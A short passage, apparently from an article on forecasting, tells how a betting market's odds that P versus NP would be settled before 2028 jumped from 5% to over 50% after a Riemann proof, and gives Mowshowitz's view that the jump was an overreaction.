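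Forecasters can also infer too much from a surprise. In the week after the Riemann proof, a betting market's odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% had been too low, but that the jump was an overreaction.
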